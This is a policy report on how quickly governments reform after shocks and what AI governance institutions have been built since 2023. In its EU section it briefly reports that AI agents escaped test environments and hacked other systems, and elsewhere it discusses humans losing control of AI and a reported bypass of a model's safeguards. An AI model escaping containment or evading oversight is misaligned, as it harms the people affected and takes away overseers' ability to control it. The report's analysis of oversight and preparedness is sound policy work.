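After two years, policy was unchanged on 68 of the 98 issues. After four years it was unchanged on 58, had changed modestly on 13 and had changed significantly on 27. The often-quoted figure of no change on about 60% of issues after four years is therefore correct, though the usual wording is less accurate. The synopsis of the book by Baumgartner and colleagues describes 60% of lobbying campaigns as having failed to change policy, but many lobbyists want to prevent a change, and they succeed when policy stays the same.

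PPI, a Washington think tank, points out that a study longer than four years might have found change on more than half of the issues. On 62 of the issues, lobbying had begun before the two-year Congress in which the researchers first studied the issue, and it continued afterwards.

In this study, a "significant" change is a decision, whether or not it has practical results. In 1982 Congress ordered the government to open a national storage site for nuclear waste by 1998. The Bush administration approved Yucca Mountain, Nevada, as the site in 2002, and Baumgartner and colleagues counted the approval as a significant change. But Nevada's politicians kept fighting the project, and Congress stopped funding it in 2011, before any waste had arrived.

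### Why a constant yearly rate misleads

If 40% of issues change within four years and the chance of change is the same every year, the yearly chance p satisfies (1 − p)⁴ = 0.6, so p is about 12%. This is higher than 10%, a quarter of 40%, because each year's chance applies only to issues that have not yet changed. At this rate, half of all issues would change within five and a half years, and 72% within ten.

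However, the rate fell during the study. In the first two years, policy changed on 30 of the 98 issues, or about 17% a year. In the next two, it changed on 10 of the remaining 68, net of any reversals, or about 8% a year. If the slower rate continued, 63% of issues would change within ten years instead of 72%.

The rate should slow somewhat, because the easy issues are settled first. A law requiring safer needles in hospitals passed both houses of Congress without an opposing vote, while a campaign by farmers to open trade with Cuba made no progress. The longer a proposal has been stuck, the more likely it is to be hard. The sampling may also have raised the early rate, since lobbyists named whatever they were busy with, and people are busiest when a decision is near.

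The chance of change also depended heavily on the president. In a statistical model that held other factors at typical values, existing policy had a 12% chance of changing within two years if the administration was not pushing to change it, and 71% if it was. If the administration defended existing policy, the chance of change fell from 24% to 6%. These estimates rest on only 12 issues where the administration pushed for change and 18 where it resisted. Lobbying money mattered much less, and the side that spent more won 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

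For a new AI law in the United States, a 12% chance of passing each year is a reasonable starting estimate, but it should be adjusted sharply down or up depending on whether the president opposes or supports the law. Most of the 98 issues involved adjusting existing programmes, so the rate for building a new system of regulation could well be lower.

### Long calm and sudden bursts

*Punctuated equilibrium* is the theory that policy hardly moves for long periods and then changes a great deal in short bursts. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones borrowed the idea from evolutionary biology and applied it to American politics in 1993. Much of the evidence comes from budgets, which contain thousands of government decisions in comparable units.

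In Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, the first step is to work out what budgets would look like if governments only made small adjustments. Spending on a programme would then equal last year's spending, plus steady growth, plus a random adjustment:

Pₜ = Pₜ₋₁ + kPₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Here Pₜ is spending in year t, k is the usual growth rate (about 4% a year for an American programme since 1947) and eₜ is the combined effect of many small influences. Such combined effects tend to follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, so yearly changes should cluster around 4% and very large ones should almost never happen.

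Changes in real budgets don't follow a bell curve. Baumgartner (2012), in *Discrediting the Status Quo*, plotted nearly 4,000 yearly changes in about sixty categories of federal spending from 1947 to 2008. Most lay between a 5% cut and a 15% rise, but extreme changes were far more common than a bell curve would predict, including some rises of more than 150%. Large changes can occur even when the typical change is small. From 1985 to 1986, the median budget change across Danish government programmes was a rise of 1.4%, but Breunig (2006) notes that the same budget cut energy and environment by more than 20%.

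Jones and Baumgartner trace the pattern to limited attention. Officials can attend to only a few problems at once, so they ignore most warnings until one becomes too vivid to dismiss, and then make up for years of neglect in a single move. American officials, for example, had plenty of information about problems at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq but treated it as unimportant until the press published photographs of guards abusing prisoners. If officials weighed all the available information about a problem each year, the many signals would average out and policy would adjust smoothly as the problem changed.

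The budget pattern has held up well. In *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgets?*, Epp and Baumgartner removed features of the American data that might have created the pattern artificially, and its overall shape barely changed. In *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) found a similar regularity in many Western democracies. They described it as a power law, a formula for how quickly events become rarer as they become more extreme. Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020) later warned in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* that the graphs researchers use to identify power laws can mislead. Large jumps are common under any of the formulas in dispute.

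*Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) found that resistance to change also grows at later stages of policymaking in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. A surge of hearings and speeches about AI is therefore weak evidence that laws and budgets will soon follow.

Bursts make an average rate even less useful for planning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy has a 3% chance of changing in an ordinary year and a 90% chance in a year of intense attention, and that one year in ten brings intense attention. The average is about 12% a year, which gives a 39% chance of reform within four years. But the chance is only 11% if none of those four years brings intense attention, and over 90% if at least one does. If AI legislation follows this pattern, most of the uncertainty is about whether such a year will come before transformative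 AI does, and that cannot be predicted from budget data.

### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed officials and lobbyists in Washington in the late 1970s, argued that concern about problems, the drafting of proposals and shifts in politics proceed largely separately. A disaster or an election can briefly bring them together, and Kingdon called this opportunity to pass a law a *policy window*. It closes when attention moves on, usually before anyone can work out a good policy from scratch, so officials use one already prepared. Before the window opens, advocates spend years "softening up" legislators and experts by getting them used to an idea.

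In an example from Baumgartner and colleagues that involved no disaster, supporters of federal money for testing infants' hearing promoted the idea in Congress for a decade before they got it into a large bill in 1999. The same study covers the biggest window of the period, which opened after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Lobbyists of every kind rushed to present their existing proposals as security measures. The trade association for makers of road signs asked for more federal money for street signs, arguing that better signs would prevent traffic jams after a terrorist attack. Some of these groups got old proposals into the new security laws, which shows that having a proposal ready helps whether or not it is a good answer to the crisis.

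### Five shocks and what followed

| Shock | Main response | Time taken | What existed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl nuclear accident, April 1986 | Two conventions, on reporting nuclear accidents and on emergency help | 5 months to signature | Most of the content, in voluntary guidelines from the IAEA |
| Attacks of September 2001 | US Department of Homeland Security | 14 months to a law | An outline from a national commission, and a bill in Congress |
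| Collapse of Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act on US financial regulation | 22 months to a law | The main regulators and some proposals, but much of the law was new |
| Sandy Hook school shooting, December 2012 | No new federal gun law | Senate defeat after 4 months | Nearly everything: a system of background checks and a plan to extend it |
| COVID-19 emergency, January 2020 | WHO Pandemic Agreement, not yet in force | More than 5 years to adoption | WHO and its health regulations, but no draft treaty |

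The two conventions that followed Chernobyl, on reporting nuclear accidents and providing assistance, came far sooner than the nine and a half years typical of treaties that entered into force. The Soviet Union had been slow to tell its neighbours about the radiation, and every government in Europe could see why a duty to report would be useful. The IAEA had published guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, so experts needed only about four weeks to draft the texts. The conventions also required little of governments, which promised to report accidents that could affect other countries but accepted no inspections. A convention on reactor safety was not ready until 1994.

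In January 2001 a commission led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman proposed a homeland security agency that would combine the Coast Guard, the Customs Service, the Border Patrol and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). A congressman introduced a bill in March, but it made no progress before the September 11 attacks. President Bush at first wanted only a small White House office, but in June 2002 he proposed a much larger department, designed in secret by a few of his aides, that would merge 22 agencies. FEMA responded poorly to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and critics blamed the merger, which they said had taken away much of its staff and authority. Congress reorganised FEMA the next year.

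Many more institutions already existed when the financial crisis began. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, emphasises that the crisis mainly gave more power to existing bodies such as central banks, finance ministries and the G20. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system, replaced a weaker forum that was ten years old. In the United States, Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed a consumer finance agency in 2007, and the Dodd-Frank Act created one in 2010. But the act also required regulators to write nearly 400 detailed rules, and five years later they had finished fewer than two thirds of them.

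After a gunman killed twenty children and six adults at Sandy Hook, President Obama backed a bill to extend the existing background check system to sales at gun shows and online. In April 2013, 54 senators voted for it, but it needed 60. A minority was able to block the bill even though the proposal was ready, public attention was intense and the White House was in favour.

COVID-19 did far more harm than any of the other four. Wilkinson and colleagues cite estimates of 19 to 36 million excess deaths and conclude that the pandemic led to little or no lasting international arrangements for dealing with similar threats. They blame disputes over the virus's origin, distrust of experts, competition for vaccines and a WHO that was already weak.

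They contrast it with WannaCry, a computer virus that infected more than 200,000 machines in a single day in May 2017 and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. A researcher stopped it that evening by registering a web address. Britain had recently set up a National Cyber Security Centre, whose experts helped coordinate the response, and the government then centralised its handling of cyberattacks. But WannaCry led to very little international governance, because no international body had the authority or a plan.

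The amount of harm is therefore a poor guide to how much reform will follow. An existing draft or organisation appears to speed up reform and shape its content, but it doesn't guarantee reform. Well-known cases like these can't show how often shocks lead to reform, because people forget most of the shocks that changed nothing.

### Whether AI governance needs a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues apply this history to AI and argue that binding global rules are close to impossible under present politics and may become feasible only after a crisis. The United States and China both want to lead in AI, and China will not let outsiders examine its companies' models. Other countries care more about getting access to AI than about restraining it. Companies also far outspend regulators. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million for two years, while the largest cloud companies were expected to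 invest $527 billion in 2026 alone.

This could change if a failure froze financial markets, an autonomous weapon drew a deadly response, or people visibly lost control of an AI system. Governments would have to decide quickly, those that usually block agreements would find it harder to do so, and doing nothing would look worse than cooperating. Many experts think an accident is the most likely trigger for an agreement.

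In the Chatham House paper, Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach "explicitly second-best" and want governments to prepare for a crisis now rather than wait for one. Officials would draft treaties in separate parts, so they could adopt whichever suited the crisis, and agree in advance on "red lines" that would trigger a response. AI safety institutes would get legal powers and money to act in an emergency. Governments would set up hotlines like the one between Washington and Moscow, and developers would build ways to shut their systems down.

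The claim that global rules need a crisis is weaker than the case for preparing. Wilkinson and colleagues chose their three main cases, the financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19, to show different kinds of response, so we can't use them to estimate how often crises lead to reform or how often reform happens without one. In another of their examples, governments amended the Montreal Protocol in 2016 without a sudden disaster beforehand. The amendment limited hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants that warm the climate, and American officials had drafted the limits years earlier. G7 leaders also founded the Financial Action Task Force without a sudden disaster.

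A crisis could also be of a kind that doesn't lead to reform. Wilkinson and colleagues expect the best results when the cause is clear, every major power suffers, the public trusts the relevant experts and an international body already covers the subject. The financial crisis met all four conditions. An AI failure that froze banks in New York, London and Shanghai on the same day might meet most of them. But if a terrorist used an American model to help make a biological weapon, Chinese officials could blame American carelessness, and scientists could argue for months over whether the model had made any difference, as they did over the origin of COVID-19. If one country's AI harmed a rival, the rival might respond by building its own AI faster.

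Laws written in a crisis can also be bad, as Wilkinson and colleagues accept. The USA PATRIOT Act became law 45 days after the September 2001 attacks. The government later used one of its sections to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls, and Congress did not end this until 2015. After the 2008 financial crisis, wealthy countries wrote most of the new financial rules, and poorer countries had little say. Punctuated equilibrium makes such mistakes more harmful, because a long period of little change usually follows a burst of reform. A hurried AI law that dealt only with the last accident could stay in place for years while developers built more dangerous systems.

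Time is the hardest problem. If reform has to wait for a crisis, C (the wait for adequate safety capacity) is the time until the crisis plus the time needed to respond, and it has to be shorter than A (the wait for transformative AI). Suppose that Kokotajlo's median of 2030 is right and a serious accident happens in early 2029. If Congress moved as fast as it did on the Dodd-Frank Act, it would pass a law at the end of 2030, and regulators would still be writing the rules in 2035. If governments moved as fast as they did on the Chernobyl conventions, they could sign an agreement in 2029, but it would probably only require them to report accidents. If Ord's median of 2038 is right, the same accident would leave enough time for either response.

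The first crisis might also be too severe to recover from. Governments can still repair the damage after a financial crash, but people who lose control of a powerful AI system might not regain it. Even good draft treaties would then be of little use. Only measures that work within hours, such as shutdown mechanisms and emergency contacts between companies, would help, and developers would have to set these up and test them before any crisis. The fallback plan of Wilkinson and colleagues therefore depends on some of the cooperation that they expect only a crisis to bring, and they admit that competition makes companies reluctant to agree even on shared emergency procedures.

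## What governments and international bodies have built for AI since 2023

Reform after a crisis tends to go faster when a suitable organisation already exists. At the start of 2023, no government had a body whose main job was to test advanced AI for dangerous abilities, and the European Union's AI law was still a draft. Governments have since founded several AI bodies, most of them within a year of the first proposal.

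| Effort | Proposal to founding, signature or legal force | Then to first working use | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Apr to Nov 2023: 6 months | First published tests in May 2024: 6 months | None; companies choose whether to give access |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Nov 2023 to Feb 2024: 3 months | First published pre-release test in Nov 2024: 9 months | None; voluntary agreements |
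| International network of AI institutes | May to Nov 2024: 6 months | First joint test in Nov 2024 | None |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Sept 2024 to Aug 2025: 11 months | First report in July 2026: 10 months | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2025 to July 2026: 12 months | Pending | None so far |
| EU AI Act | Apr 2021 to Aug 2024: 39 months | Enforcement over general-purpose models from Aug 2026: 24 months | Evaluations, market restrictions and fines |
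| Council of Europe AI convention | 2019 to Sept 2024: about 5 years | Britain, an early signatory, had not ratified by June 2026 | Depends on each country's own law |
| US export controls | Law passed in Aug 2018 | First used on an AI model in June 2026: 94 months | Licences, with criminal and civil penalties |

The five new bodies took between three and twelve months to found, while the treaties that entered into force took a median of nine and a half years. This comparison makes AI governance look faster than it is, because a minister can set up a research institute just by announcing and funding it. None of the five can compel a developer to do anything. The AI Act and the convention, which create legal duties, took years.

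### The British and American institutes

Rishi Sunak's government announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in time for the summit it hosted at Bletchley Park that November. The institute's founding document is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. The institute published its first test results six months after the summit and had more than a hundred technical staff by 2025. Its first report on trends in frontier AI, in December 2025, drew on tests of more than thirty systems, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a review by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing.

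The AI Security Institute, as it is now called, says on its official page that its mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. It can test a model only if the developer hands it over. According to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, Keir Starmer's government planned a bill on large language models that would also have made the institute more independent of ministers. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd answered for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

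In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release the previous week, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The institute has the skills to examine the strongest models, and leading companies often let it, but they can stop at any time. It therefore has the ability to act, the second of the three steps, only while companies cooperate.

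Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute in London in November 2023, the same week the British one began. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts its funding at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, although most of the leading developers are American. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and the Associated Press now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

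Britain had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) interpreted the new name, together with a new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, as a turn towards national security. The network of institutes later dropped "safety" from its name too. All three still test models or develop methods for testing them, and a model that helps people attack computer networks is a concern under either name. The changes matter less for the work itself than as a sign of which arguments for AI testing governments now find persuasive.

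### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a law on products. It sorted uses of AI by risk and set strict duties for systems that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. It had almost nothing on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and became a political issue only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The European Parliament added duties for developers of these models in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for them that autumn, and negotiators settled the text in December after a final session of about three days.

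The act entered into force in August 2024. Developers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). These powers took effect 63 months after the first proposal and 38 months after the Parliament's amendments, when lawmakers began to write the rules for today's leading developers. That is fast for a law across 27 countries, but AI went from passing school exams to proving major theorems in the same period.

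Other parts of the act are behind schedule. The code of practice that explains the duties for general-purpose models came out in July 2025, two months late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, partly because the standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies would need to follow.

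The Commission may soon make its first serious use of the new powers. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations as soon as December. Some lawyers think the act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the act does not apply to some of the most dangerous things developers do, because a model could escape control while its developer is still testing it.

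### The directive of 12 June 2026

The fastest government intervention used a law that Congress passed before any of these institutes existed. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with safeguards against hacking misuse. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

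A company that CNN identified as Amazon had told officials about a way around Fable's safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. His department relied on a 2018 law that lets it control emerging technologies essential to national security, a power it had never used, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

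The legal basis is doubtful. Anthropic's customers use its models over the internet and never receive a copy, and export control experts told Reuters that the regulations do not cover remote access. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), a lawyers' analysis, calls it novel for the department to treat either a model or access to it as an export. Anthropic complied without going to court, so no judge has ruled on the question.

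On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the order on Mythos 5. On 30 June, eighteen days after his first letter, he lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had promised to deter and address security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). OpenAI also changed its plans at the government's request, releasing GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at first, though it said it did not want this to become the long-term default (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

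The directive changed what a developer did within hours, which is the third step on the three-step scale. It worked quickly because the legal power already existed, one minister could use it, and the target was a single company under American law. An agreement between states has none of these advantages. For C, the wait for adequate safety capacity, this suggests that the time between a decision and its effect can be close to zero once the legal powers are in place.

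The decision itself was less impressive. Anthropic complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. More than eighty cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for government and companies to cooperate on frontier model releases, but officials bypassed that process in its first big case. Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear and fair procedures. Congress has not passed one, so the next such order could again depend on one official's judgement of a disputed finding.

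### Summits, a network and a convention

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Leading companies made voluntary safety commitments at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. The host governments then changed the theme from safety to "action" in Paris in February 2025 and to "impact" in New Delhi in February 2026. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration. No summit has produced a binding rule. The most durable results of the first two summits are a yearly scientific report and a network linking national AI institutes.

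Ten governments and the European Union agreed in Seoul to form the network. Its members met in San Francisco six months later, after testing a model together. They have since tested AI agents jointly and published points of agreement on how to run automated evaluations. This work is useful because two institutes that measure the same model differently cannot tell whether it has crossed a shared limit. But the network has no authority over its members or over companies.

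The only treaty so far is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union. The Council's ministers adopted the text in May 2024, and the United States, Britain, the European Union and seven other states signed it on 5 September. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records that a member of the House of Lords was still asking on 23 June 2026 when Britain would ratify.

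Even if fully ratified, the convention would do little about dangerous frontier models. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, exempts national security work and most research, and lets each government decide how to apply its principles to private companies. After five years of effort, the treaty leaves out most of the hard questions about powerful AI, much as delegates negotiating the Pandemic Agreement postponed the hard questions there.

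### The United Nations and Shanghai

Members of the United Nations agreed in September 2024 to create an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The General Assembly settled the terms in August 2025 and appointed forty experts in February 2026, over American objections. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, twenty-one months after the agreement, which is quick for the United Nations. Governments held their first dialogue in Geneva the same month. The panel can give every country the same evidence, including poorer countries whose governments would otherwise lack it. The dialogue is not a forum for negotiating rules.

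China has started a separate organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. Its purposes include the beneficial, safe and fair development of AI. In a statement, the chair of the accompanying conference also called for early-warning systems and international ways to manage crises. It is not yet clear whether the organisation will try to restrain Chinese developers.

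At a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to set up a multilateral framework for AI risks by 2027, with independent and credible oversight, according to The Brussels Times. He has no means of bringing the United States or China into such a framework. Governments will miss his earlier deadline of the end of 2026 for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

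### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, which have the strongest AI developers, talk mainly to each other about AI. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

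Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China's account was that AI should stay under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the meeting contains that agreement, as Voice of America pointed out in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

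An incident channel is worth having even if the two governments agree on nothing else. If an AI agent from one country damages systems in the other, officials will need to find out quickly whether it was an attack or an accident. The older hotline between Washington and Moscow served a similar purpose without requiring either side to give up weapons. The channel's value depends on whether officials staff it, practise using it and decide beforehand what they would report. Neither government has published those details, so the channel appears to be only at its first step.

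### The proposed Manchester Compact

Shortly before Andy Burnham became Britain's prime minister in July 2026, Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham's AI Question* found that his team did not see AI as a priority in itself. By 22 September Burnham was telling the UN General Assembly that he would put AI at the heart of Britain's year leading the G20, the group of the largest economies, and seek a single set of global principles and standards, according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*.

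On 29 November the directors of the AI Security Institute warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham in a letter that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they stressed how uncertain they were. They also saw no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more powerful systems, The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham read from the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day in reply to the MP Liam Byrne, who published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The institute released the text as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

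At the same hearing, Burnham named his proposed accord the "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails: people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers must be open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami this month.

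G20 leaders meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, fourteen months after Burnham's speech at the UN. Agreeing the compact by then would be faster than any treaty in this report's comparison, and about as fast as the G20 would have responded to the financial crisis if it had needed to start from principles. Burnham has conceded that the world can't wait until then to act. Al Bayan notes that the compact is still only a British proposal, and few people in government know what form it will take, according to Politico reporting summarized in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. The compact needs the approval of the United States and China, but in September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

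One senior figure told Politico that Britain would have to build something like a coalition of the willing. Such a group could adopt the trade restrictions that Trager proposes for his standards body, but none of Burnham's four guardrails includes a penalty.

### A survey of 24 countries

The World Internet Conference's review includes the broadest attempt so far to measure what governments have built. Zeng Yi, of Renmin University in Beijing, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, led the project. Researchers checked public documents from 24 countries against 22 indicators, grouped into six areas. Each indicator has a checklist of yes-or-no facts, such as whether a national safety institute exists. Based on these facts, the team put each country in one of five tiers, with S at the top, followed by A to D. It counts S and A as "relatively stable arrangements".

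| Area | Share of assessments in the top two tiers | Weakest indicator in the area |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Resources and ability to implement: 7 of 24 countries |
| Monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Registering AI systems and auditing their activity: 6 |
| International coordination and capacity building | 41% | Sharing information and holding exercises across borders: 7 |
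| Verification and compliance | 36% | Reporting incidents and near misses: 6 |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Limiting and controlling how AI is deployed: 5 |
| Accountability | 27% | Governing data, supply chains and open models: 5 |

The overall share, weighted by the number of indicators in each area, is about 39%. Sixteen countries have stable arrangements for writing and updating technical standards, and fourteen take part in international bodies, but only six have a working system for reporting incidents. Governments have likewise been quicker since 2023 to found bodies and join meetings than to build the means to intervene. The thirteen high-income countries did better overall than the eight upper-middle-income and three poorer ones.

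The method has some strengths. Several indicators require a record of an actual penalty, inspection or exercise since January 2024, so passing a rule is not enough. The World Internet Conference also published the rules for each tier, so outsiders can see how easily a country can reach the top two. For laws and policies, a country can reach tier A with one state or provincial AI law and one investigation of a product, even if it has no national AI law.

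Public documents are a poor measure of capability, however. A dedicated AI governance budget of any size satisfies one of the checks, so the British and American institutes count equally despite the eightfold difference in funding. The evidence for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, includes companies' own reports on their models. A country could therefore score well because it is home to a careful developer, even if its government could not test anything. France, Germany and Italy all receive credit for the same EU rules. The researchers also recorded a "no" when they found no evidence, which penalises governments that publish little.

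The writing group came from Chinese institutions, and the contributors included Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei as well as European safety researchers. The World Internet Conference published no country totals or rankings, which leaves little scope for favouring China but also means the survey can't show whether the countries that matter most for frontier AI are better prepared than the rest. The researchers may have missed arrangements that governments did not publicise, so the survey is best used as a lower estimate of how many countries have a given arrangement on paper. It can't measure whether an arrangement would work against a determined developer or in an emergency.

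### Leicht's case that international governance stalled

Going from no testing institute to a pre-release test of a leading model in about a year is unusually fast for a government. The UN panel also moved unusually fast, reporting within two years of governments promising to create it. People who are hopeful about coordination can also point to the British institute, which has no legal powers but whose warning letter changed Prime Minister Burnham's public position within a day. Burnham would not have received that letter if Sunak's government had waited for a crisis before founding the institute.

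The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that such activity has little to do with the agreements that matter. Writing before the events of 2026, he distinguishes agreements made before powerful AI arrives from those made in reaction to it, and thinks preventive agreements are close to impossible. He thinks no design for one can work while the main governments do not want it, though many advocates see a coordination problem that a clever enough design would solve.

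In his account, the United States needs little from other countries on AI. Most frontier developers are American and the country controls much of the chip supply, so it could impose stricter rules at home if it wanted them. Any agreement worth having would let outsiders see model weights or training methods that the United States and China both regard as strategic secrets. Middle powers such as Britain lack leverage, and both great powers may suspect them of using safety to catch up.

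Leicht adds a timing problem that would remain even if interests aligned. Governments keep changing their view of what AI is, and each change reopens deals they have already made. His example is the AI Act, for which technical officials had spent two years working out compromises suited to a consumer product law. Heads of government then began to see AI as a matter of economic power, distrusted those compromises, and nearly let the law fail. A global treaty that takes years to negotiate would go through several such changes.

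He therefore wants people to prepare for narrow deals made in a hurry. His model is the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with one danger from one country and won Chinese and Russian support. He thinks advocates should make sure that officials in likely mediators such as Switzerland, Qatar and India understand AI, and should have short proposals ready that leaders can adopt separately. Wilkinson and colleagues give much the same advice, based on the history of crises.

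Much of 2026 fits Leicht's account. The June directive, the year's most forceful action, was unilateral and cut off America's allies as well as its rivals. The agreement between Washington and Beijing on incidents is narrow and bilateral, and the leaders' understanding on military decisions is not in writing. No binding international limit on frontier AI exists or is under formal negotiation. Burnham's campaign also began after AI had visibly accelerated, and he strengthened it within days of an AI-assisted cyberattack on Britain's welfare ministry.

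Leicht's claim that governments barely notice AI has held up less well. He based it partly on their mild response in 2025 to an American plan that ranked countries by how many advanced chips they could buy. The June directive that cut off foreign users' access to Fable set off what Manthorpe calls a major panic among AI thinkers outside the United States. The American position has shifted too, since the United States would hardly have agreed to a dialogue with China if it wanted nothing from other governments on AI. Leicht could answer that this is another of the changes of mind that break up agreements. But the AI agreements made so far are so weak that little would be lost if they broke up, and the change may make stronger ones possible.

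His central distinction also has a problem. He counts the Iran deal as reactive because governments already knew how destructive nuclear weapons were, although its purpose was to prevent a bomb that Iran had not built. By that standard, almost any AI agreement signed from now on would be reactive, including one that stopped a dangerous system before anyone trained it. The useful part of his argument is the narrower claim that broad agreements requiring several years of calm negotiation will probably fail, while shorter ones that great powers already have a reason to want may succeed.

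The Manchester summit will be a fair test of Leicht's argument. Another declaration of principles would be compatible with everything he wrote, because governments have been signing those since Bletchley. An accord giving independent experts the right to examine models from American and Chinese developers would be strong evidence against him, but governments have less than a year to reach one.

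## What AI companies have built since 2023

In the autumn of 2026, two American developers agreed to let independent evaluators work in their offices, though no law required it. Companies can act faster than governments because a chief executive can cancel a release or stop a training run in a day. But the executive can reverse that decision just as quickly, and competitors don't have to make the same one.

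### Safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under the policy, the company names a dangerous ability in advance, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, and tests new models for it. If a model comes close to having that ability, the company must put specified security measures and safeguards in place before releasing it. OpenAI published a framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit to write such frameworks, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025.

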